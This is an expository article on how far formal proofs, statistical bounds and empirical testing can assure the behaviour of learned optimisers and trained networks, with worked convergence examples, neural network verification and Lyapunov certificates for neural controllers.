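# Formal guarantees and empirical confidence for learned systems without closed-form equations

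## Learned optimisers, closed-form equations and kinds of guarantee

An optimisation algorithm is a procedure for finding the input at which a function takes its smallest value. Many computing problems take this form. To sharpen a blurred photograph, a program searches for the image that, when blurred, best matches the photograph. To train a neural network, engineers search for weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) that make its errors on a set of examples small. Rearranging an equation rarely solves such problems, so the usual method starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

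Gradient descent is the simplest version. The gradient of a function f at a point x, written ∇f(x), points in the direction in which f rises fastest, so a small move the other way lowers f. The method repeats that move:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − α∇f(xₜ)

Here t counts the steps and α is the step size. *Learning to Optimize*, a survey of the field by Chen, Chen and colleagues, observes that most hand-written methods fit in a few lines and that theory guarantees their performance on a stated class of problems.

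Those guarantees usually concern convergence. The successive guesses x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, called iterates, converge if they approach a single limit as the number of steps grows without bound. Ideally the limit is the lowest point of the function. For a function with many dips, this is usually too hard to guarantee, so the target becomes a critical point, where the gradient is zero. (At a kink, such as that of |x| at 0, a function has no single slope. A set of slopes called a generalised gradient is used instead, and the point is critical if the set contains zero.) *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize* (Sucker and Ochs, 2024) uses this target, for example. It is weaker than reaching the lowest point, since the bottom of a shallow dip far above that point is also critical.

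### Learning the rule

A learned optimiser is a program, usually a neural network, that computes the steps in place of a hand-written rule, after training on many example problems. In symbols,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + g(∇f(xₜ), hₜ, θ)

where g is the network, hₜ is its memory of earlier steps and θ stands for its weights. Training runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop the network, with its current θ, works on a sample problem for a fixed number of steps T, and the program adds up the values f(x₁) + … + f(x_T). In the outer loop an ordinary optimiser adjusts θ so that this sum, averaged over many sample problems, goes down. Afterwards the engineers freeze θ and apply the rule to new problems.

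Learning to learn is a decades-old idea, but the current line of work has two main starting points. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, studied how to describe a small image patch as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary. The standard solver, ISTA, repeats one step built from two matrices and a threshold, often many times. Gregor and LeCun stopped the procedure after a few steps and trained the matrices and thresholds to give the best possible answer by that point. With a dictionary of 100 patterns, one step of the trained version, LISTA, reached an error that took FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA, 18 steps. With 400 patterns, FISTA needed 35 steps to match one step of LISTA. A second trained design, based on a different solver, reached the same error as that solver with a tenth of the computation.

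Gregor and LeCun explained that such a large improvement on a good algorithm, which they said looks like wishful thinking, was possible because they wanted good answers only for inputs from the same distribution as the training samples, whereas ISTA has to work for every input. They also warned that the trained version was not guaranteed to converge to the true optimum if run for more steps than it had in training.

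Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the whole update rule with a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. The same network, with the same weights, handles each coordinate of x separately. It outperformed carefully tuned hand-written methods on random quadratic functions and on training a small network to read handwritten digits. Designers ordinarily analyse a class of problems and build a method around its properties, but with this approach they specify the class by supplying examples.

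Recent learned optimisers are much more capable. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained an update rule on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images, using 4.5 hours of GPU time. They then used the rule to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the training tasks. It was competitive with a well-tuned AdamW, a standard hand-written optimiser.

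Learned optimisers can be much faster than classical ones on familiar problems. *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (Sambharya and Stellato, 2025) compares several methods given ten steps each to recover a signal from noisy measurements. On the median test problem, the error was about 91% of the signal's energy for ISTA and 66% for FISTA, both classical methods, but less than 0.01% for GLISTA, a learned method descended from LISTA. Training does not always produce such a gain. The original LISTA design, which has far more weights to fit, did slightly worse than FISTA under the paper's training method.

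### Three things "no closed-form equation" can mean

A closed-form equation here means an explicit formula whose structure lets someone derive a property on paper. For example, consider gradient descent with step size α on f(x) = ½cx², where c is positive. The gradient is cx, so each step multiplies x by 1 − αc. This proves that the iterates converge to zero from every starting point if α is between 0 and 2/c.

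People who say a learned system lacks a closed-form equation may be describing any of three situations, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The update rule may have a formula with no usable structure. According to Moudgil and colleagues, the network design that Celo2 adapts has 197 parameters, so the whole formula could be printed on a page and evaluated for any input. But it has no part like the factor 1 − αc from which its long-run behaviour could be derived. Some researchers respond by looking for rules with readable structure. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) describes a search that produces explicit, compact equations for updating a network's weights.

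The difficulty may instead lie in the function to be minimised, or in the environment the system acts on, if these are accessible only through samples. In the digit-reading experiment, Andrychowicz and colleagues estimated both f and its gradient from random batches of 128 images. More generally, as Sucker and Ochs point out, nobody can observe a whole function during training. A run gives values only along its path, which depends on where it starts and how long it lasts. The same difficulty arises with a hand-written rule. The algebra for ½cx² worked because the function had a known formula.

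Finally, correctness may have no mathematical specification. No equation defines a handwritten 7, for example. To test whether their fast codes were good enough for reading digits, Gregor and LeCun trained a classifier on the codes and counted its mistakes on a labelled test set. In one version of the experiment, going from 5 steps to 50 cut the numerical error of the codes by about a third, but the share of misread digits fell only from 2.33% to 2.29%. A theorem about the numerical error would therefore not have been a theorem about reading accuracy. Another of the 2016 tasks, restyling a photograph in the manner of a painting, has the same limitation, because the optimiser lowers a score but a viewer must judge whether the picture looks right.

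### Three strengths of assurance

A worst-case guarantee is a proved statement that holds for every problem in a stated class. A high-probability guarantee is a proved statement that holds for most problems drawn from a stated distribution, with a stated chance of error. Empirical confidence is trust supported by observed success, without a theorem showing that the success will extend to new cases.

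Sambharya and Stellato provide all three for one task, deblurring images of handwritten letters with OSQP, a hand-designed solver. They counted the steps until one more step would move the iterate by less than 0.01.

| Kind of assurance | What it covers | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case guarantee (estimated) | Every problem in the class | 80,932 |
| High-probability guarantee | At least 99% of problems from the distribution, with less than a 1% chance that the bound is wrong | 508 |
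| Empirical record | 99% of the problems in the experiment | 320 |

The worst-case figure is, if anything, too low, because it was calculated from the most optimistic convergence rate that the samples allowed. On a second task, tracking a vehicle from noisy position readings, the corresponding numbers were 64 million, 162 and 150. Worst-case figures are so high because they must cover the hardest problem in the class, even if it rarely arises.

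The figure in the middle row is higher than the one in the bottom row because it allows for the chance that the sampled problems were unusually easy. The researchers ran the solver on N randomly drawn problems, counted the fraction that missed the target, and applied a theorem that bounds the true failure rate. The theorem adds a margin that depends on log(2/δ)/N, where δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong, here one in ten thousand. If no run fails, the bound on the failure rate is about 63% after 10 problems, 9% after 100 and 1% after 1,000, so the researchers could give no figure covering 99% of problems until they had a thousand samples. The bound never reaches zero, however many steps the solver takes, whereas a worst-case guarantee can rule out failure.

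This comparison used a hand-written solver. With a learned rule, the top row is normally blank, because replacing the algorithm's steps with trained ones removes the usual grounds for proving convergence. The other two rows can still be filled in. After ten steps, GLISTA's error was at or below −39.2 decibels on 90% of the test problems, and the high-probability guarantee was −38 (on this scale, −40 means one ten-thousandth of the signal's energy). A guarantee of this kind can therefore be only slightly weaker than the measured result.

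### Training experience, held-out tests and distribution shift

During training, a learned optimiser runs on very many problems and its results improve. Those results are biased evidence of how it will perform on new problems, because the engineers adjusted the weights until those particular results looked good. Choosing the best of several trained versions introduces a milder form of the same bias. A held-out test avoids both biases by using problems that played no part in training or in choosing the version. Andrychowicz and colleagues used such a test. They periodically froze the optimiser and evaluated it, kept the version that scored best, and then reported its average performance on freshly sampled problems.

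In practice the separation can be partial. Celo2 was trained only on small images, but Moudgil and colleagues chose design details such as network size by comparing how well different versions trained a 30-million-parameter language model. The billion-parameter run therefore tested Celo2 at a new scale, but not on a new kind of task. They also left the step size for the user to set, tried a range of values on the test tasks, and reported the best result. They tuned AdamW as well, so the comparison is reasonable. Someone who can do only one training run should still expect a less favourable result than the published one, because the published step size was chosen using the test results.

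Even a clean held-out test usually draws its cases from the same source as the training problems. Distribution shift is a difference, sometimes a slight-looking one, between the cases met in training or testing and the cases met in use. Researchers found out through testing how the following optimisers respond to it. The 2016 optimiser coped with a network twice as wide as the one it trained on, but failed after a change in the simple function that each unit of the network applies. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) reports that it also could not handle much longer runs. Celo2 remained stable far outside its training range, at a scale where VeLO, an earlier rule that took 4,000 months of processor time to train, broke down.

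Distribution shift affects each kind of assurance differently. A worst-case guarantee covers every problem in its class, so it still holds when some of those problems become more or less common. A high-probability guarantee covers only the distribution it specifies, and if the distribution changes, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the cases at hand. A test record has the same limitation, and it may also be unclear what distribution the tests came from. Most learned optimisers, though, have no known worst-case guarantee. It remains an open question how much assurance experience can provide instead, and whether any amount of experience could justify the kind of confidence people place in a proof.

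## Why classical convergence proofs do not carry over to a learned rule

A classical convergence proof relies on facts that nobody knows about most learned optimisers. The simplest such proof, for gradient descent on a quadratic function, shows what those facts are.

### A classical proof in full

Consider again the function f(x) = ½cx², where c is positive and measures how sharply the function curves. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by q = 1 − αc, so xₜ = qᵗx₀ at every step t. We can prove this by induction. The formula holds at t = 0, and if it holds at some step t, the next iterate is q · qᵗx₀ = qᵗ⁺¹x₀, so it also holds at t + 1. The starting case and the link from each case to the next together cover every step.

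The minimum is at zero, and the distance from it after t steps is |q|ᵗ|x₀|. If |q| is below 1, this distance eventually falls below any tolerance and stays there. If |q| is above 1, it grows without bound from every starting point except zero. If q = −1, the iterates alternate between x₀ and −x₀, and if q = 1, they never move. Gradient descent therefore converges to the minimum from every starting point exactly when q lies between −1 and 1, which means 0 < α < 2/c.

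With c = 2 the function is x² and α must be below 1. A step size of 0.4 gives q = 0.2, so from x₀ = 1 the iterates are 0.2, 0.04, 0.008 and so on, and the ninth is within a millionth of the minimum. A step size of 1.1 gives q = −1.2, so the iterates begin −1.2, 1.44, −1.73, and the 50th is more than 9,000 away from the minimum.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that a quadratic function of many variables splits into separate problems of this kind, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions. The step size must be below the limit for the most sharply curved direction. If the curvatures are 20 and 1, the limit is 2/20 = 0.1, so a step size of 0.09 converges and one of 0.11 diverges.

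The proof used a formula for the update rule, a geometric property of the function (the curvature is c everywhere), and induction to extend a one-step calculation to all steps. A weaker geometric property can be enough. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, each step of gradient descent lowers f by at least α(1 − αL/2)|∇f(xₜ)|², which is positive if α is below 2/L. If f also has a lower bound, the total decrease cannot exceed f(x₀) minus that bound, so the gradient must shrink to zero. This argument works even for functions with many local minima.

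Even for a hand-written rule, the proof can stop applying if the geometric property fails. Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks by gradient descent and measured the largest curvature along the way. It typically rose to 2/α, the level at which the quadratic calculation predicts divergence, and then stayed there or just above. In one run with α = 0.01, the iterates began to swing more and more widely once the curvature passed 200, and about 215 steps later the loss (the value of f) jumped. The loss then resumed falling, unevenly, and the run did not diverge. Step sizes small enough to avoid this behavior made training much slower, in one case taking 3,700 steps instead of 1,000. So a method can work well even where the standard proof does not apply.

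### A learned rule with a small constant error

Suppose that training on f(x) = x² produces a rule almost identical to gradient descent with α = 0.4, except for a small constant error:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + 0.0001

This kind of error is plausible because ordinary training does not force a network's output to be exactly zero wherever the gradient is zero. The iterates converge to x = 0.000125, the solution of x = 0.2x + 0.0001. The gradient there is 0.00025, so this is not a critical point.

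| Step | Loss, exact rule | Loss, rule with constant error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20 | 1.1 × 10⁻²⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

If the engineers stop each training run once the loss is below 10⁻⁶, both rules finish at step five and look equally good. A stricter threshold would expose this error, but a small enough error would still pass. For many purposes, a loss of 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ is good enough. The example shows only that success in training does not establish convergence to a critical point, even in a case simple enough to solve by hand.

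Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, proved a general version. They studied gradient descent in which each gradient carries an error b, with |b|² ≤ m|∇f|² + ζ². Here m, which is below 1, limits the part of the error that scales with the gradient, and ζ limits the part that does not. Without random noise, and with a small enough step size, the average squared gradient over T steps is at most

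2F/(αT(1 − m)) + ζ²/(1 − m)

where F is the initial gap between f and its minimum. The first term vanishes as T grows, but the second stays the same however long the run. In the example m = 0 and ζ = 0.00025, so the theorem allows a final gradient of up to 0.00025, which is exactly where the rule gets stuck.

If ζ is zero, the method still converges. For instance, the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.28xₜ is gradient descent with every gradient 10% too small, and it still reaches the minimum, but more slowly. A 10% error that shrinks with the gradient therefore does not prevent convergence, whereas a fixed error of one ten-thousandth does. A large fixed error can even make the iterates diverge. Ajalloeian and Stich give a function whose slope never exceeds 1 and subtract 2 from every gradient. The iterates then go to infinity from any starting point above 1, whatever the step size.

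### What training can observe

The error in these examples was visible in the formula, but with a trained network engineers have to look for it in runs. Those runs show only the iterates reached from the chosen starting points in a limited number of steps. Sucker and Ochs argue that this typically rules out both taking limits and using induction.

The starting points matter because an induction step has to cover every point that the iterates might reach. Consider the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + 0.01xₜ³, again on f(x) = x². It converges to zero from any starting point between −5 and 5, so training runs that start in that range all succeed. From 9, however, the next iterates are 9.09, 9.33 and 9.98, and they keep growing. Simple algebra on the formula gives the boundary, about 8.94, but training runs give only a list of starting points from which the rule worked.

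The training objective covers only a fixed number of steps, but convergence depends on what happens after the last one. Two rules that agree over those steps therefore get the same score, even if one diverges afterwards.

This happens in practice as well. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, note that training usually restarts each sample problem from a random state, so the optimiser practises mostly on early steps. Small errors accumulate along a run, which makes later steps more likely to diverge. They saved the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and started most later runs from such states. They also had the learned rule imitate a hand-written optimiser early in training. Together, the two changes raised a simple learned rule's accuracy on an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps from 32% to 75%. Much of the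 benefit came from the imitation, but in a separate comparison on a language model, resuming from saved states gave a further advantage that grew at later steps. Such methods let an optimiser practise on a longer range of steps, but that range is still finite.

*Deep FlexQP* (2025) describes formal performance guarantees for learned optimisers as an open challenge. According to *Learning inexact alternating minimization for convex problems with quadratic coupling* (2026), researchers who have proved convergence have usually restricted the steps the network may take.

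### Convergence as a tail event

A finite run, however long, cannot establish whether a sequence converges. A sequence converges to a point if, for every tolerance, there is a step after which all iterates stay within that tolerance of the point. Replacing the first million iterates with arbitrary numbers would not change whether the sequence converges. Probability theorists call an event that does not depend on any finite number of iterates a tail event.

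A finite run can neither confirm nor refute convergence. An iterate may start moving again after barely changing for a million steps, or settle down after oscillating for just as long. Other claims are easier to test. A finite run can confirm that the loss falls below 10⁻⁶ at some point, and it can refute, though never confirm, the claim that the loss never rises.

For example, let x start at 1 and then increase by 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After a million steps, x is about 14.4 and each step adds only about a millionth, so x would look constant on a plot. But x grows without bound.

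The proof for ½cx² avoided this difficulty because the formula determines every later iterate and is simple enough to work out where the iterates go. A learned rule with frozen weights and no random numbers also determines every later iterate, but nobody has a comparable way to work out where they go.

### Conditions that together imply convergence

Since convergence is unobservable, Sucker and Ochs looked for properties of a run that imply it and that someone can check step by step. They used a theorem by Attouch, Bolte and Svaiter (2010), in *Convergence of descent methods for semi-algebraic and tame problems*, which applies however an algorithm chooses its steps. In the form that Sucker and Ochs use, it has three main conditions:

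- Sufficient decrease: f(xₜ₊₁) + A|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|² ≤ f(xₜ). Every step lowers f by at least A times the square of the step's length.
- Relative error: |∇f(xₜ₊₁)| ≤ B|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ|. The gradient at the new point is at most B times the length of the step just taken, so steps can become very short only where the function is nearly flat. (At a kink, a generalised gradient takes the place of ∇f.)
- Boundedness: all the iterates stay within some fixed distance of the origin.

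The positive constants A and B must stay the same for the whole run. The function must have a lower bound and satisfy a continuity requirement that every continuous function meets. If it is also a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz function, the iterates converge to a critical point.

Sufficient decrease makes the steps shrink. Because f has a lower bound, it can fall only by a finite total, so the squared step lengths have a finite sum. The relative-error condition then forces the gradient to zero. Boundedness keeps the iterates from going to infinity. They could still wander slowly forever, since steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have a finite sum of squares but an infinite total length. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, showed that even on a very smooth function, gradient descent can stay in a bounded region and never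 settle on a point.

The Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property excludes such functions. Near a minimum, a function is usually almost flat, so the gradient is tiny and gives little push. The property says, roughly, that rescaling the function's values can turn this flat bottom into a sharp point. Formally, near each critical point x* there is an increasing, concave function φ with φ(0) = 0 such that

φ′(f(x) − f(x*)) · |∇f(x)| ≥ 1

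at nearby points where f is slightly above f(x*). For f(x) = x², the choice φ(s) = √s works. It turns x² into |x|, whose slope has size 1 right up to the minimum, and the product on the left equals exactly 1. The class is very large. It includes every function whose graph can be described with finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, such as polynomials, absolute values and the squared error of a neural network built from piecewise-linear units. Sucker and Ochs note that most functions met in practice belong to it.

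With this property, Attouch and colleagues show that once the iterates are close enough to the limit point x*,

2|xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| ≤ |xₜ − xₜ₋₁| + (B/A)[φ(f(xₜ) − f(x*)) − φ(f(xₜ₊₁) − f(x*))]

Summing this over all later steps cancels every φ term except the first and last. The path therefore has finite length, so it must converge to a single point.

For gradient descent, both step conditions can be proved for every step at once. The step is −α∇f(xₜ), so the size of the gradient at xₜ is the step's length divided by α. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, sufficient decrease holds with A = 1/α − L/2 and the relative-error condition holds with B = 1/α + L. For f(x) = x² with α = 0.4, L = 2, so A = 1.5 and B = 4.5. An unrestricted learned rule has no such formula relating the length of its step to the gradient, so neither condition can be derived this way.

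### Why decrease alone is not enough

Checking that the loss keeps falling is not enough to establish convergence to a critical point. Sucker and Ochs describe the belief that sufficient decrease ensures such convergence as a common misconception. In one of their counterexamples, the function is ½x² + ½y² and the rule shrinks x by 10% at each step but never changes y. Every step satisfies sufficient decrease with A = 9.5, but the iterates approach a point with x = 0 and y at its starting value, which is not critical unless y started at zero. The relative-error condition fails because the steps shrink to zero but the gradient does not.

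Another of their counterexamples applies the sequence 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on to f(x) = e⁻ˣ. The sequence satisfies sufficient decrease and the relative-error condition with B = 1, but it has no limit. Boundedness is the only condition it violates. It does converge under the weaker definition that Martin and Furieri (2024) use in *Learning to optimize with convergence guarantees using nonlinear system theory*, which requires only that the steps and the gradient shrink to zero. For functions of the polynomial kind, *Majorization-minimization procedures and convergence of SQP methods for semi-algebraic and tame programs* (2014) proves under similar conditions that either the iterates converge to a critical point or their distance from the origin grows without bound.

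Starting from 1 on f(x) = x², the rule with the constant error, xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + 0.0001, stays bounded and also satisfies sufficient decrease with A = 1.5, the same constant as exact gradient descent. It fails the relative-error condition because its steps shrink to zero while its gradient levels off at 0.00025. The smallest B that satisfies the condition is 0.7 at step five, about 600 at step ten and about 6 billion at step twenty. If B is fixed at 4.5 beforehand, the failure appears at step seven, but a run with a loss threshold of 10⁻⁶ would have ended at step five.

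A finite run cannot expose the failure unless B is fixed beforehand. Sucker and Ochs checked 500 steps per problem in their experiment on quadratic functions. If no step has length zero, the largest gradient divided by the shortest step gives a B that fits all 500. They therefore treated the relative-error condition as automatically satisfied and tested only sufficient decrease, which the rule with the constant error would have passed. They also recorded whether the loss fell below 10⁻¹⁶, and the rule would have failed that check. They acknowledge that nobody can observe a whole run, so checking the conditions in practice only approximates what their theorem, a statistical guarantee built on these conditions, requires.

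## Proving properties of a trained network by computation

A trained network with frozen weights is a finite formula. People can derive little about it by hand, but a computer can work through it case by case, which researchers call neural network verification. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a successful verification covers every input in a stated range, even if the range contains infinitely many.

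### A network as a set of constraints

Most verifiers were designed for networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. If z is positive, the ReLU is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

Consider a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y:

a = max(0, x + 1)
b = max(0, x)
y = a − 2b

Suppose the specification requires y to stay at or below 1.2 whenever x is between −1 and 1. A verifier searches for an x in that range with y above 1.2. Each of the two ReLUs is either active or inactive, which gives four cases, each involving only linear equations and inequalities.

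| a | b | Possible x | Output y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | −1 to 0 | 1 + x | 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 to 1 | 1 − x | 1 |
| Inactive | Inactive | −1 only | 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | None | None | None |

No case contains a violation, so the property holds for every x in the range. Testing a thousand inputs would also have found no violation, but it could not have ruled out a narrow spike between two of them.

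A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that a verifier can skip most of them. It extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, so that a ReLU's output can temporarily have the wrong value for its input during the search. The program repairs these errors as it goes, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only after five repairs have failed. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine all the others.

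Their test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Together they took up less than 3 megabytes and could replace a 2-gigabyte lookup table. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and speed of an intruding aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong right". Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. They also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

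### Why the general problem is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would lead to fast methods for all of them.

The proof starts from a known member of the family, 3-SAT. This problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate that clause:

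1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these results for n clauses outputs n exactly when all the clauses are true. A few more ReLUs exclude inputs that are not close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

One input is enough to show that a property fails, and anyone can check that input by running the network once. No known method always gives such short evidence that a property holds. The verifier's evidence is the full set of cases it has eliminated, which can be enormous. However, the theorem concerns the hardest networks that someone could construct, and networks trained for practical use may be easier to verify.

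### Bounds and branching

Modern verifiers try to avoid case analysis by computing a bound on the output. The crudest way is to track the range of each neuron. In the example, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to establish the limit of 1.2, because it combines the value of a at x = 1 with a value that b takes only when x is zero or negative.

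Linear bound propagation gives better results because it keeps each neuron's dependence on x. Here a equals x + 1 over the whole range. The graph of b has a bend, but the straight line λx never rises above it if λ is between 0 and 1. Replacing b with this line gives

y ≤ x + 1 − 2λx = 1 + (1 − 2λ)x

With λ = 0 the bound is again 2. With λ = ½ the x term disappears and y is at most 1, which proves the property without any splitting. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, searches for good bounds of this kind by gradient ascent. The search is not guaranteed to find the best slope, but it can still produce a proof because every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

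If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. Suppose it had kept λ = 0 and split the range at x = 0. For x ≤ 0, b = 0, so y = 1 + x. For x ≥ 0, b = x, so y = 1 − x. In both parts, y is at most 1. In a larger problem, each part either passes, yields a counterexample or needs another split. If time runs out first, the verifier returns "unknown", which is not evidence of a violation.

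### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The field measures its progress in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table gives its results on five of the problem sets.

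| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Suitable advice over a range of flight conditions | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Same class for all points in a box around a sentence's rewordings | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
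| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem, taking at most two minutes on each, although some of these problems had originally taken days or never finished. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16 but were harder to verify, partly because they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Difficulty also depends on how the problems were selected. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer set excluded problems that a simple method could solve.

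Researchers also lack a specification for the image properties, so they use labelled examples instead. A person labels one photograph, for example as a cat, and the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of it. The distance is too small for the proof to cover a second photograph of the same cat. In the transformer problems, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its full range.

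Verifiers are complicated programs, and they make mistakes. In the competition, a claimed proof counts unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tenth-placed tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. No tool refuted any of them, but the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other problems, so the extra proofs may be genuine or come from a bug. To catch such errors, some problem sets have answers known in advance. One of these sets encodes 100 3-SAT formulas as networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their proof. On another, which has deliberately hidden counterexamples, even α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer.

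Many verifiers work with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds to a limited number of digits, so its output can differ slightly from the one in the proof. Reluplex also rounds, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore did not guarantee correct answers. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

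### Certificates for behaviour over time

All these properties concern a single pass through a network, whereas convergence concerns repeated passes, with each output changing the state from which the next step starts. A verifier could treat a hundred steps as one network a hundred times as deep, but the result would not cover later steps.

A Lyapunov function solves this problem. It assigns to each state x a number V(x), comparable to energy, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, verify that for every state in a chosen box with V(x) below a threshold ρ, the next state is still in the box and

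V(xₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − κ)V(xₜ)

where κ is a fixed positive number. By induction, V(xₜ) is at most (1 − κ)ᵗV(x₀), which shrinks to zero, so the system approaches its target from every starting state with V below ρ. These states form the certified region of attraction. The condition mentions only one step, so a computer can check it for all states in the box, and the induction then covers all later times.

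Take the previous section's rules for minimising f(x) = x², with V(x) = x². The rule with the constant error, xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + 0.0001, passed a training threshold of 10⁻⁶ but fails the Lyapunov check at x = 0, where V rises from zero to 10⁻⁸. The rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.2xₜ + 0.01xₜ³ passes the check for every x between −8 and 8. Each step there multiplies x by at most 0.84, so V falls by at least 29%, which proves that the rule converges from any starting point in the interval.

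For most nonlinear systems, there is no general method for finding V. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) credits Chang and colleagues with popularising the idea of training a network to propose V together with the controller. A learner adjusts the network until the conditions hold at sampled states. A checker then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains the network. The process ends when the checker proves that no violation exists. The learner doesn't have to be reliable, because the checker rejects any proposal that violates the conditions.

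In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) illustrate one round of this loop on a system with two state variables that is known to have no polynomial Lyapunov function. Their candidate V is a network with eight ReLUs that divides the square of states into 16 regions and is linear on each. A linear function on a polygon takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough to establish that V is positive. To check the decrease condition, the program ran branch and bound on the system's exact equations. It found violations in ten regions and returned them for further training. Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a Lyapunov function of this type is co-NP-complete, so finding a violation is as hard as 3-SAT.

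Some design choices make the check easier. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks that are positive away from the target by construction, which leaves fewer conditions to verify. The area right around the target is hard to verify because V and its decrease both approach zero there, leaving the checker almost no margin. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a solver verified a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, except in a small neighbourhood of the target, where a classical test based on the system's linear approximation replaced the solver.

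Shi and colleagues went further by training the controller and V so that the verifier's bounds would suffice for a proof. The table shows how the computation required grew with the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers are needed to describe the state. The last column gives the size of the certified region divided by the size of the box.

| System | Dimensions | Final verification time | Sub-regions examined | Share of box certified |
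|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 1.8 seconds | 12 | 88% |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 2.7 seconds | 17,940 | 8% |
| Drone moving in a plane | 6 | 49 seconds | 154 million | 1% |
| Same drone, state estimated from sensors | 8 | 0.8 hours | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

Part of the fall in the last column is due to geometry, since even the largest ball that fits inside an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it. The box may also contain states from which no controller could recover. The drone results were still a large improvement on the previous best method, which needed 1.1 and 8.9 hours to certify regions 16 and 164 times smaller.

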